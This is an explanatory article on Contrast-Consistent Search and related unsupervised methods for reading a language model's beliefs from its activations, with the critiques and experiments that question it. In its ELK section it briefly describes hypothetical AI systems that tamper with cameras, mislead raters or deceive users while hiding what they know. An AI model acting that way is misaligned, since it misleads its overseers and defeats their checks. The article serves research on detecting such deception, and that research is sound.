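# The case for abandoning consistency-based unsupervised truth discovery

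## What is consistency-based truth discovery, and why do some researchers want to drop it?

Consistency-based truth discovery is a family of techniques for finding what a language model takes to be true without supplying any correct answers. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a coherent believer gives them probabilities that add up to one. If a language model has anything like beliefs, something in its internal workings should follow this rule, and researchers might find the beliefs by searching for whatever does. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Across ten sets of questions, CCS was about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. From 2023 on, other researchers repeated and extended the experiments, and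 came to doubt that the consistency rule explained much of the result. Some of them concluded that the field should drop CCS, and perhaps the wider approach too.

### The problem of latent knowledge

The problem slightly predates the method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses the predictions to choose actions with good-looking results. Some plans would look good only because they tamper with the cameras, so that the screen shows happy people whatever is really happening. A model that predicts this footage well must account for the tampering, so it contains information that nobody watching the footage can see. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and uses but that its outputs may not report.

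The natural remedy is to train the model to answer questions about the scene, with people marking the answers, but two different ways of answering can earn the same marks. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a shorter account of the problem, calls them "direct translation" and the "human simulator". A direct translator reports what the model has worked out, while a human simulator reports what a person with the same footage would conclude. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a simple example, in which a camera watches a diamond. The diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and hacked the camera so that the diamond still appears. The footage is identical in both cases, so the human simulator gives identical answers. A grader who sees only the footage will mark those answers right every time, and will mark the direct translator wrong when it reports the theft.

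A more ordinary version of this problem arises with language models. Burns and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters cannot catch. Hiring more raters does not help when none of them knows the answer. A member of the Google DeepMind team that later criticised CCS gave much the same reason for working without labels in a talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. The speaker said that people lack labels in exactly the cases where the risk is highest, because it is easier to measure how well a system performs than to learn why it behaves as it does.

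Collin Burns, the first author of the 2022 paper, had another reason for avoiding labels. A method that learns from human answers may work on questions people can check but fail on questions they can't, and no experiment on checkable questions will reveal this. A method that never sees human answers has no built-in reason to fail at that boundary, so its success on checkable questions is at least some evidence about the others. Burns applied the same standard to a model's outputs, because a raw language model predicts what a person would write, and relying on its answers therefore also brings in human opinion. He also saw a gap in his argument, since results from the models of 2022 might not carry over cleanly to much stronger ones. The 2022 models might represent only what a person would say is true, while a much stronger model might also represent its own view.

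The problem is still open, and researchers still describe it in nearly the same terms. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of steering a model towards true answers on tasks that people cannot supervise. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains the model on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation, which includes CCS, uses no correct labels.

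### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Training a linear probe therefore amounts to choosing a direction in the space of activations, and the probe then measures how far along that direction each text lies. Researchers usually choose the direction by fitting the weights to many statements already labeled true or false, but CCS has to choose it without labels.

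The method uses contrast pairs. A researcher writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Exactly one of the two texts is right, and the researcher does not need to know which. This works for any question with two opposite answers. For example, a film review can be written once followed by "positive" and once by "negative". The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token.

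The two halves of a pair now differ in two respects. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is obvious and useless, and one is true and the other false, which is what the researcher wants. To get rid of the useless difference, Burns and colleagues normalised each half separately. They averaged the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracted that average from each "Yes" text, then did the same for the "No" texts with their own average. After this the two halves no longer sit in two separate clusters. (The authors also rescaled the activations, but considered that step less essential.)

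Next comes the probe. It takes a normalised list of activations φ and returns

p = σ(θ·φ + b)

where θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 so that it can serve as a probability. Write p⁺ for the output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the output on the "No" text. Training looks for the θ and b that make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

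Consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

Confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The two probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller output, 0.2² = 0.04, which makes the total loss for the pair 0.05.

Neither penalty is enough alone. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent but useless, and only the confidence loss penalises it, at 0.25 a pair. If a probe answers 0 to everything, its confidence loss is 0 but its consistency loss is 1. The confidence loss also has a small flaw, because it favours low outputs for no good reason. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.1 are as decisive as 0.9 and 0.2, but the first pair has a loss of 0.01 and the second 0.04. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge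 discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper with the fullest criticism of CCS, uses a symmetrical version of the confidence loss instead.

Once trained, the probe can be used to answer questions. Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", but they rarely agree exactly, so CCS averages them. In the example, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is taken to be "Yes".

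CCS might also classify the example question as "No". If the outputs were reversed, with 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", the two losses would be the same and the average would be 0.15. CCS sorts the questions into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide, scoring each set of predictions both ways round and keeping the higher score. This uses only one bit of information from the labels for each test set, but it means that CCS can never score below 50 per cent, an advantage that the models' direct answers did not have.

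The 2022 paper described a way to do without the labels but did not use it. If two statements land in different groups, one of them is false, so the compound statement "both are true" is also false, and the group it lands in is the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. The 2022 experiments also needed labels to give every training set equal numbers of questions with each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalanced training sets can stop the method from working.

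Much of the later argument depends on a simpler method, which Burns and colleagues included for comparison. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard statistical technique that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. To apply it to contrast pairs, one builds and normalises the pairs as before, subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations in each pair, and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Each question's answer then depends on whether its difference is positive or negative along that direction. The reasoning is that the two texts in a pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so the main thing left after subtraction should be related to truth. PCA on contrast pairs has no explicit consistency condition and does not involve probabilities.

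### What the 2022 study found

Burns and colleagues tested six language models that are small and old by present standards: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. They turned ten public datasets into questions with two possible answers. The tasks included judging whether a review is positive, naming the topic of a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the more sensible ending of a story, and answering questions about a passage. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, 60 per cent for training and 40 per cent for testing, and worded each dataset's questions in about nine ways.

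The main baseline was to ask the model directly and take whichever answer it gave the higher probability. Because models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, the threshold for this baseline was set so that half the predictions fell on each side. An ordinary probe trained with the correct labels served as a ceiling.

| Model | Direct answers, calibrated | CCS | PCA on contrast pairs | Probe with labels |
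|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over datasets and wordings. The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2, compared with 67.2 for direct answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much across different wordings of the same task.

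That four-point average gain was uneven across models. T5 gained almost 13 points, RoBERTa lost two, and the four models other than T5 gained a little under two on average. The labelled probe reached 83.7 per cent, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking the model and training on the right answers. In 2022, the size of the gain surprised people less than the fact that a method could beat guessing without labels or access to the model's outputs.

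Other experiments in the paper tested whether CCS had found something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Another experiment used DeBERTa in a setting where its outputs carry little information about the answer. CCS still classified Amazon reviews with 93.7 per cent accuracy, while the best result from the outputs was 71.6 per cent. So CCS does more than copy a model's answers. It is harder to say whether it finds truth, since a review's sentiment is a strong and simple feature, and a probe could do well by tracking whether the word attached to the review matches its tone.

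The experiment closest to the original problem used misleading prompts. Before each test question came a list of other questions with absurd answers (human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon). The aim was to make the model give wrong answers too while still representing the right ones internally. With UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

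This result is suggestive, but the paper's own caveats weaken it considerably. The prefix had little effect on most of the models, and GPT-J's direct answers became more accurate. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect as one with wrong answers, so the odd format, rather than imitation of the falsehoods, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. The result also depended on which activations CCS used. UnifiedQA has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. CCS held up on the encoder's activations, but on the decoder's its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, about as much as that of the direct answers.

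Results on a somewhat later model are just as uneven. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran CCS on Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model, over nine datasets. On plain statements about which number is larger or which country a city is in, it scored 99 or 100 per cent when they read the activations at the answer. On a dataset that asks whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, it scored 54 per cent, barely above chance. On some datasets in between, accuracy varied widely with the random seed used in training.

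Burns was more cautious than many of his readers. He did not think the paper showed that existing models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, or that future models will represent the truth of a statement in some simple way when no human knows the answer. It also did not show that anyone can separate what a model believes from what a person would say, in present or future models. It recovered no superhuman knowledge and did not test whether CCS catches a model that is actively deceiving its users. The method was also unfinished, since it sometimes did no better than chance for reasons he could not explain. According to the paper, CCS can only work if the model actually evaluates whether its input text is true, which requires more than being capable of doing so.

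CCS needed very little data, sometimes only a single contrast pair, and PCA on contrast pairs came within about a point of it. Burns and colleagues counted this in the method's favour. They inferred that truth is a salient feature, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation in the activations and is therefore easy to find. The same finding pointed towards the later criticism, because if CCS works only when truth is salient, it should fail whenever something else is more salient.

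### The critics' argument

The case for dropping the approach draws on several papers, above all that of Farquhar and colleagues. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. **The consistency condition does little of the work.** PCA on contrast pairs does nearly as well without it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. When Schouten and Bloem removed each half of the loss in turn, taking out the consistency term cost less accuracy than taking out the confidence term. On this view the contrast pairs produce most of the result, and the logic that motivated CCS adds little.

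2. **Arbitrary features satisfy the condition.** Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, however meaningless, there is a probe that reproduces the sorting and has a perfect CCS loss. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found knowledge. The proof concerns which probes could exist. It leaves open whether a linear probe can express them and whether training would ever arrive at them.

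3. **In practice the probes find whatever is salient.** Here the evidence is experimental. When Farquhar and colleagues inserted the opinion of a fictional Alice into film reviews, unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. Alice was a distractor, a salient feature with no bearing on the right answer. With newer models and a wider range of methods, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the full paper by Canavan and colleagues, reports that highly salient features lowered the accuracy of every method tested.

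4. **Nobody can pick out the model's own belief from its look-alikes.** A model that predicts text from the internet has good use for representations of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these is a truth-like feature, as consistent under negation as the model's own view. Burns expected there to be only a few and had a plan for sorting them. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, but neither side had a count to offer.

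5. **Repairs do not remove these faults.** Extra consistency conditions might screen out crude distractors. But if a model can simulate another agent's beliefs, the simulated beliefs will probably meet the extra conditions too. Farquhar and colleagues offered this as speculation, since they could test only the methods that existed in 2023. Canavan and colleagues have since tried several newer combinations, and none of them reliably coped with all three of their challenges, of which salient distractors are one.

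People who call for abandoning consistency-based truth discovery have meant different things, and the consequences depend on what they want to drop. The narrowest proposal is to drop only CCS, meaning its particular loss and the probe that minimises it. The theorem and most of the experiments are directly about CCS. Someone could accept these results, stop using CCS and still work with contrast pairs, which Farquhar and colleagues think may remain useful for studying what goes on inside models.

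Some researchers want to drop all consistency methods, meaning any method that precisely specifies a property knowledge should have and searches the model for a feature with that property. The theorem does not cover the whole family, because a different loss would need a different proof. The broader case therefore rests mainly on the argument from look-alikes, so the DeepMind researchers were less sure of it. They put the chance that such methods would not directly help alignment at 70 per cent, compared with more than 95 per cent for CCS.

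The broadest proposal is to give up all unsupervised elicitation. This would include methods that use no probe, such as Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a 2025 technique that searches for a logically consistent set of labels that the model can predict from one another. Researchers would then have to rely on some form of human labels, which is the problem ARC started with. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend this. They noted that supervised methods need accurate human labels even for systems that know more than people do, and said it was unclear whether this difficulty is greater than the one facing unsupervised methods.

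## Does the consistency condition do any of the work?

The first reason to doubt the consistency condition comes from the 2022 study itself. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with two methods that use the same contrast pairs but have no consistency loss. One was PCA on contrast pairs. The other, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences between paired activations fall into two tight groups. It divides the variance inside the groups by the variance of all the points, and keeps the direction where this ratio is lowest. In the main comparison CCS averaged 71.2 per cent, bimodal salience search 69.8 and PCA 69.2. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the two simpler methods, 70.2 and 70.1.)

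Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with a 2023 argument based on these numbers. The simpler methods reach 98 and 97 per cent of the accuracy of CCS. All three methods use contrast pairs, but only CCS has the consistency loss, so the pairs must account for nearly all of the result. Anyone looking for truth in a model's activations could start with contrast pairs and a standard statistical technique, without the consistency loss.

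The ratios slightly overstate how well the simpler methods do, because guessing already scores 50 per cent. Bimodal salience search achieves 93 per cent of CCS's accuracy above that baseline, and PCA achieves 91 per cent. The averages also exclude T0, because its developers had trained it on most of the test datasets. That was a good reason to exclude it when comparing CCS with the model's own answers, but it matters less when comparing two probes on the same activations. On T0, CCS scored 77.6 per cent and PCA only 58.9. Including T0 widens the gap between them from two points to almost five. Bimodal salience search scored 76.7 on T0 and stays within about a point of CCS overall, so the argument still holds, but it is stronger for that method than for PCA.

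### The consistency inside PCA

CCS and PCA have more in common than their descriptions suggest. CCS answers "Yes" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The sigmoid function always rises, so p⁺ is larger than p⁻ exactly when θ·φ⁺ + b is larger than θ·φ⁻ + b. The constant b cancels, which leaves

θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) uses this algebra to show that CCS classifies a question using only the difference between its two texts. PCA on contrast pairs does the same, so after training the two methods differ only in the direction each uses.

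Their ways of choosing it also overlap. Take any direction, and let x be the position of a "Yes" text along it and y the position of the matching "No" text. PCA picks the direction in which x − y has the highest variance. Normalisation has already made x and y average to zero, so this variance is simply the average of (x − y)². Writing E for an average over all the pairs and multiplying out,

Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy]

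The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term is large when x and y tend to have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. Schouten and Bloem credit Nora Belrose and colleagues with pointing out this decomposition.

Suppose the two texts in a pair lie at 2 and −2. The confidence terms contribute 4 + 4 = 8 and the consistency term contributes 8, so the pair adds 16 to the total that PCA maximises. If both texts lie at 2, the consistency term is −8, which cancels the confidence terms, and the pair adds nothing. PCA therefore tends to find directions that put the two texts on opposite sides, although nobody designed it to do so.

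But its version of consistency is weaker than the one in CCS. A pair at 7 and 3 contributes 16, the same as the pair at 2 and −2, because only the difference counts. The sigmoid function turns 7 and 3 into probabilities of 0.999 and 0.953, so both "Yes" and "No" come out as almost certainly true. The consistency loss in CCS would be about 0.91 for this pair, close to its maximum of 1, and zero for the pair at 2 and −2.

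Because PCA also rewards a loose form of consistency, its similar accuracy in the 2022 comparison could mean either that consistency contributes nothing or that both methods depend on it. Only experiments that vary the weight given to consistency can separate these explanations.

### What happens when the condition is removed

Schouten and Bloem ran the most direct experiment, on Llama-2-7b. They trained probes with the full CCS loss, with the confidence term alone and with the consistency term alone, on five datasets where CCS already worked well. Each figure is the average percentage accuracy over 30 random starting points.

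| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The confidence term alone comes within three points of the full method on four of the five datasets, while the consistency term alone does badly on all five. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the original motivation, since Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

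Schouten and Bloem tested whether that trivial answer explained why consistency alone failed. They blocked it in two ways, by fixing the length of the weight vector and by removing directions in which the training activations did not vary at all. Accuracy was still only 58 to 77 per cent. They explain that a probe can satisfy the consistency condition by using a direction in which the activations hardly vary. Every text then lies close to zero along that direction, so every output is close to 0.5 and the two probabilities add up to about one. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. With well-made contrast pairs, the difference between a right and a wrong answer is often one of these.

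On the datasets tested, the consistency term still helps, mainly by making the method more reliable, and it raises average accuracy a little. Without it, accuracy on film reviews fell by six points and varied much more with the random starting point, with a standard deviation of nine points compared with almost none for full CCS. Accuracy on the translations was similarly unstable. The result is limited because the tests left out the harder datasets where CCS itself was unreliable.

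Consistency matters much more in another of their experiments. The scores above come from activations at the answer itself. When Schouten and Bloem instead read the activations at the full stop after it, PCA fell to 56 per cent on number comparisons, 51 on cities and 53 on Amazon reviews. CCS scored 92, 98 and 93. The information PCA needed was still there, but it was no longer in the direction of greatest variance. On cities and Amazon reviews the second direction PCA found would have given 97 and 92 per cent, and on number comparisons the fourth would have given 94. PCA always uses the first, and here that was probably just a direction in which the activations vary a lot for some other reason. A method that also checks whether the two texts move in opposite ways can reject such a direction. (Schouten and Bloem's own reformulation of CCS, which measures consistency relative to overall variance,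 also worked on these three datasets.)

### Other loss functions on the same pairs

Fry and colleagues built a loss in which the weight given to consistency can be adjusted. For each direction, they took the positions x and y of the two texts in a pair and measured the displacement, x − y, and the midpoint, (x + y)/2. The midpoint is zero when the two texts lie equally far on opposite sides of the origin. The loss rewards large displacements and penalises midpoints far from zero, and a setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the balance. At λ = 0 the midpoint has no effect and the method is effectively PCA, while near λ = 1 consistency dominates.

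The setting that came closest to CCS was always 0.9 or higher. Probes trained this way pointed in much the same direction as CCS probes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Separate runs of CCS averaged 0.78 with each other. PCA found quite different directions, with a similarity of only 0.17 to those of CCS. So CCS does behave like a method that gives consistency a lot of weight.

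This emphasis did not improve average accuracy. CCS averaged 71.1 per cent and PCA 73.1 across five datasets and four sets of activations from UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The adjustable loss reached 75.6 when Fry and colleagues used labels to choose the λ that gave the highest accuracy, so that result was not fully unsupervised. They concluded that CCS works because of the contrast pairs and that the particular loss is not essential.

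About four-fifths of the adjustable loss's advantage over CCS comes from three of the twenty combinations of dataset and activations. In one of them, news topics with DeBERTa, CCS scored 50 per cent and PCA 82.5. But on Amazon reviews, with activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS scored 94 per cent and PCA 77. When the three worst cases for CCS are left out, CCS averaged nearly two points more than PCA. Changing the loss can therefore make a large difference on a particular dataset, but nobody could have predicted from the logic of negation which loss would do better in which case.

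Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods' answers to individual questions. If two methods are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they should agree on 68 per cent of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In every case the researchers examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. The researchers took this as evidence that the consistency condition has little effect.

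That is fairly weak evidence by itself. Some questions are harder than others, so any two reasonable methods will tend to fail on the same ones, especially if both work from the same activations. The accuracy scores from the same study are stronger evidence. Across the layers of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, did as well as CCS or better. At the layer used for the main experiments, both also varied less between runs than CCS did. However, the researchers reported every CCS run, while Burns and colleagues had trained ten probes each time and kept the one with the lowest loss, so CCS may look less stable here than it would be in normal use.

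### Untrained probes and the choice of sign

Beating an untrained probe is a lower standard for CCS than beating PCA. Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) reports the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 per cent. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes averaged about 75 per cent.

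A probe that has learned nothing can do this because of how Roger scored it. As in the 2022 study, he used the test labels to decide which of the two groups counted as "Yes". A probe that gets 30 per cent of the questions right under one assignment gets 70 per cent right under the other, so its recorded score is 70 per cent.

Only two labellings are possible, so choosing between them takes one bit of supervision. A single question with a known answer would usually be enough if the probe is accurate. With a probe that is right 71 per cent of the time, though, one question would pick the wrong labelling 29 per cent of the time, so a handful of known answers would be safer.

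Choosing the sign takes only one bit, but it greatly raises the average score of random probes. Reversing all of a probe's weights reverses all its answers, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either version, so random probes would average exactly 50 per cent without the choice of sign. An average of 75 means that individual probes typically fall far above or far below 50, and the scoring counts both as successes. Coin-flipping would gain very little from the same rule, because the better of the two labellings would average only about 52 per cent on a test set of 400 questions.

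The 75 per cent arises because the activations for right and wrong answers on these easy datasets differ so much, in so many directions, that a direction chosen at random will often separate them. Roger also found many different trained probes with similar accuracy. These results support the claim of Burns and colleagues that truth, or something correlated with it, is salient. They also mean that a score of 75 per cent on such a dataset is not evidence about the consistency loss.

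Choosing a probe's sign separately for each test set can also hide the fact that the right sign differs between datasets. Suppose a probe gets 70 per cent of film reviews right but only 30 per cent of news questions. In practice it would be useless unless its user knew to reverse its answers for news, yet both datasets would count as 70 per cent in the average. To avoid this in one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues fixed the sign using one group of questions and tested the probe on another.

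Researchers can do without the test labels, for example by using conjunctions as Bashkansky and colleagues did, but the old practice has continued. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced ICM, reports CCS's accuracy using the better of its two directions and the best layer of the network. CCS therefore had more help from the labels than in 2022, but its accuracy on one of the three benchmarks was still only 53 per cent. Roger's other recommendation has been adopted more widely. Canavan and colleagues, whose team includes Roger, routinely test a random probe alongside CCS and PCA.

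### Accurate answers from inconsistent probabilities

Roger also measured whether CCS probes were actually consistent on new questions. A useful point of comparison is a probe that gives the same output p to every text. Its confidence loss is p² and its consistency loss is (2p − 1)², so its total loss is

L = p² + (2p − 1)²

The slope of this curve is 10p − 4, which is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. A probe that ignores its input can therefore achieve a loss of 0.2 by always answering 0.4. Trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on test questions.

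These probes had overfitted, or adapted too closely to their training questions. On new questions they often gave high probabilities to both "Yes" and "No", or low probabilities to both. They could still classify the questions correctly, because classification depends only on which output is larger. Suppose the right answer is "Yes" and a probe gives 0.99 to "Yes" and 0.90 to "No". The probe gets the question right, because 0.99 is larger than 0.90. But its consistency loss is 0.89², or about 0.79, and its confidence loss is 0.81. The total of 1.60 is eight times the loss of the constant answer.

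Fry and colleagues found a similar mismatch on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. With activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the CCS outputs looked confident, but accuracy was 52 per cent. With activations from the decoder, the outputs clustered around 0.5 and accuracy was 98 per cent. UnifiedQA's developers had trained it on BoolQ, so the high accuracy is unsurprising. But judging the probes by their confidence would still have favoured the wrong one, and Fry and colleagues suggested no longer treating these outputs as probabilities.

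CCS was supposed to work because a model's beliefs obey the laws of probability and the probe finds whatever obeys them. But in some of Roger's tests, the probes gave mostly right answers while breaking the rule meant to identify those answers as beliefs. This damages the original account more than the comparison with PCA does.

### Burns's replies

Burns welcomed Roger's experiments in a comment on the post and accepted most of his points, including the need to compare against random probes. Roger had written that CCS beats random probes, but not by a huge margin. Burns disagreed, replying that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy cuts errors fivefold. He also doubted that random probes would do so well in most settings, since UnifiedQA had been trained specifically to answer questions and the datasets were easy.

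Burns's arithmetic is right for the case he chose. On the broader set of tests run by Fry and colleagues, random probes averaged 63.9 per cent accuracy and CCS averaged 71.1, so CCS made only about a fifth fewer errors. A probe trained with labels averaged 86.7. Burns was right that random probes do worse on harder material, but CCS does worse too, and its advantage over them shrinks.

He responded to the test-loss result by saying that accuracy matters considerably more than loss. He saw CCS as a way to cluster examples into two groups, and wanted the groups to match the right answers. He was also less worried about overfitting than Roger was, because the method needs no labels, so a researcher who wants answers to new, difficult questions can train on those questions. Another commenter objected that papers on unsupervised learning normally have a test set as well.

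Clustering is a fair description of what CCS does, and it explains the evidence better than the probability account. But if a high loss is compatible with good accuracy, researchers lose a warning sign they might have relied on. Burns wanted CCS for questions whose answers nobody knows, where researchers can't measure accuracy and can check only the loss. A low loss would have been a reason to believe the probe. Without that check, they would have to trust that the clusters mean the same thing on the hard questions as they did on the easy ones.

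Critics can fairly claim that the average accuracy of CCS is no evidence for the theory behind it, because methods with a weaker form of consistency do about as well and the strict form fails when used alone. But it is wrong to say that consistency does nothing. It makes training more stable, and at the full stop it makes the difference between a nearly perfect method and one close to guessing.

The proponents also keep the contrast pairs, which every successful method here depends on. The pairs already encode negation, because a researcher builds each one by attaching two answers that cannot both be right. Most of the useful logic in CCS seems to come from this step, before anyone chooses a loss. The step does not guarantee that a probe finds truth, since any other property that reliably changes with the answer will also separate the pairs.

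## Can consistency single out knowledge, even in theory?

Critics argued in 2023 that even a probe that met the CCS conditions perfectly would not necessarily have found what the model believes. Such a probe would always give one statement in each contrast pair a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) supports this view with philosophical arguments and some experiments. Farquhar and colleagues proved a stronger version of it.

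### Other properties that obey the rule

For any proposition A, the probability of A and the probability of its negation add up to one, whatever A is about. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that A need not be a plain statement x. It could be "x is true and commonly believed". By ordinary logic the negation of that is "x is false or x is not commonly believed", so

Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

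The same holds for "x is true or commonly believed", and for any other property substituted for "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that coherence alone cannot separate a model's encoding of truth from its encodings of other concepts. In their view, also checking the remaining axioms of probability, such as that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add, would exclude some alternatives but would not come close to isolating truth.

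CCS does not measure quite what this identity describes. It applies one probe to both x and the negation of x, and penalises the probe unless the two outputs add up to one. If a statement is true but few people believe it, a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" gives it 0. The probe also gives 0 to the negation, which is false. The outputs add up to 0, so the consistency loss is 1, and CCS would penalise this probe on every obscure fact. To satisfy the identity, the probe would have to apply one rule to plain statements and a different rule to negated ones.

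The other example, "x is believed by most people", doesn't need such a trick. If most people hold an opinion on every question, then either x or its negation has a majority (ties aside), and the property passes the CCS test. It differs from truth only on popular misconceptions, which are among the cases where finding out a model's knowledge would be most useful. So the argument succeeds, but fewer natural alternatives to truth pass the test than the identity suggests.

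Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that CCS could not recover how sure a model is, even if it found the right feature. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.4. A probe that output these numbers would have a confidence loss of 0.4² = 0.16. Outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead would cut the loss to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, however uncertain the model is. At best, the probe shows which statements the model accepts. Some loss functions do reward accurate probabilities, but they compare each probability with the right answer, which requires labels.

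### The experiments on LLaMA 30B

Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model from Meta with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They used six labelled sets of statements assembled by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, covering animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. About half of the 6,084 statements were true, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", and the rest were false, such as "Rome is the name of a country". Another set covered capital cities. Levinstein and Herrmann then wrote negations of some of the scientific facts and company statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

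They first used labels to train probes, which were small neural networks, and kept the best of ten at each layer. Probes trained on every topic except scientific facts scored 81 to 83 per cent on the facts, but only 37 to 41 per cent on the negated facts. Across both topics and three layers, five of the six results on negated statements were below 50 per cent. Scores well below chance point to a systematic error, and the probes probably largely ignored the word "doesn't" and judged the rest of the sentence. When the researchers added the plain facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

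They then ran CCS, using each plain statement and its negation as a contrast pair. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest score CCS can get. The losses, however, were very low. These are the results for probes with one hidden layer of 100 units:

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output on plain statements | Average output on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
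| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probe detected negation. It gave nearly every plain statement a value close to 1 and nearly every negated one a value close to 0. These values are consistent and confident, but only about half of the plain statements are true, so the probe was useless for finding truth. At layer 52, it detected some other feature that was no better for finding truth.

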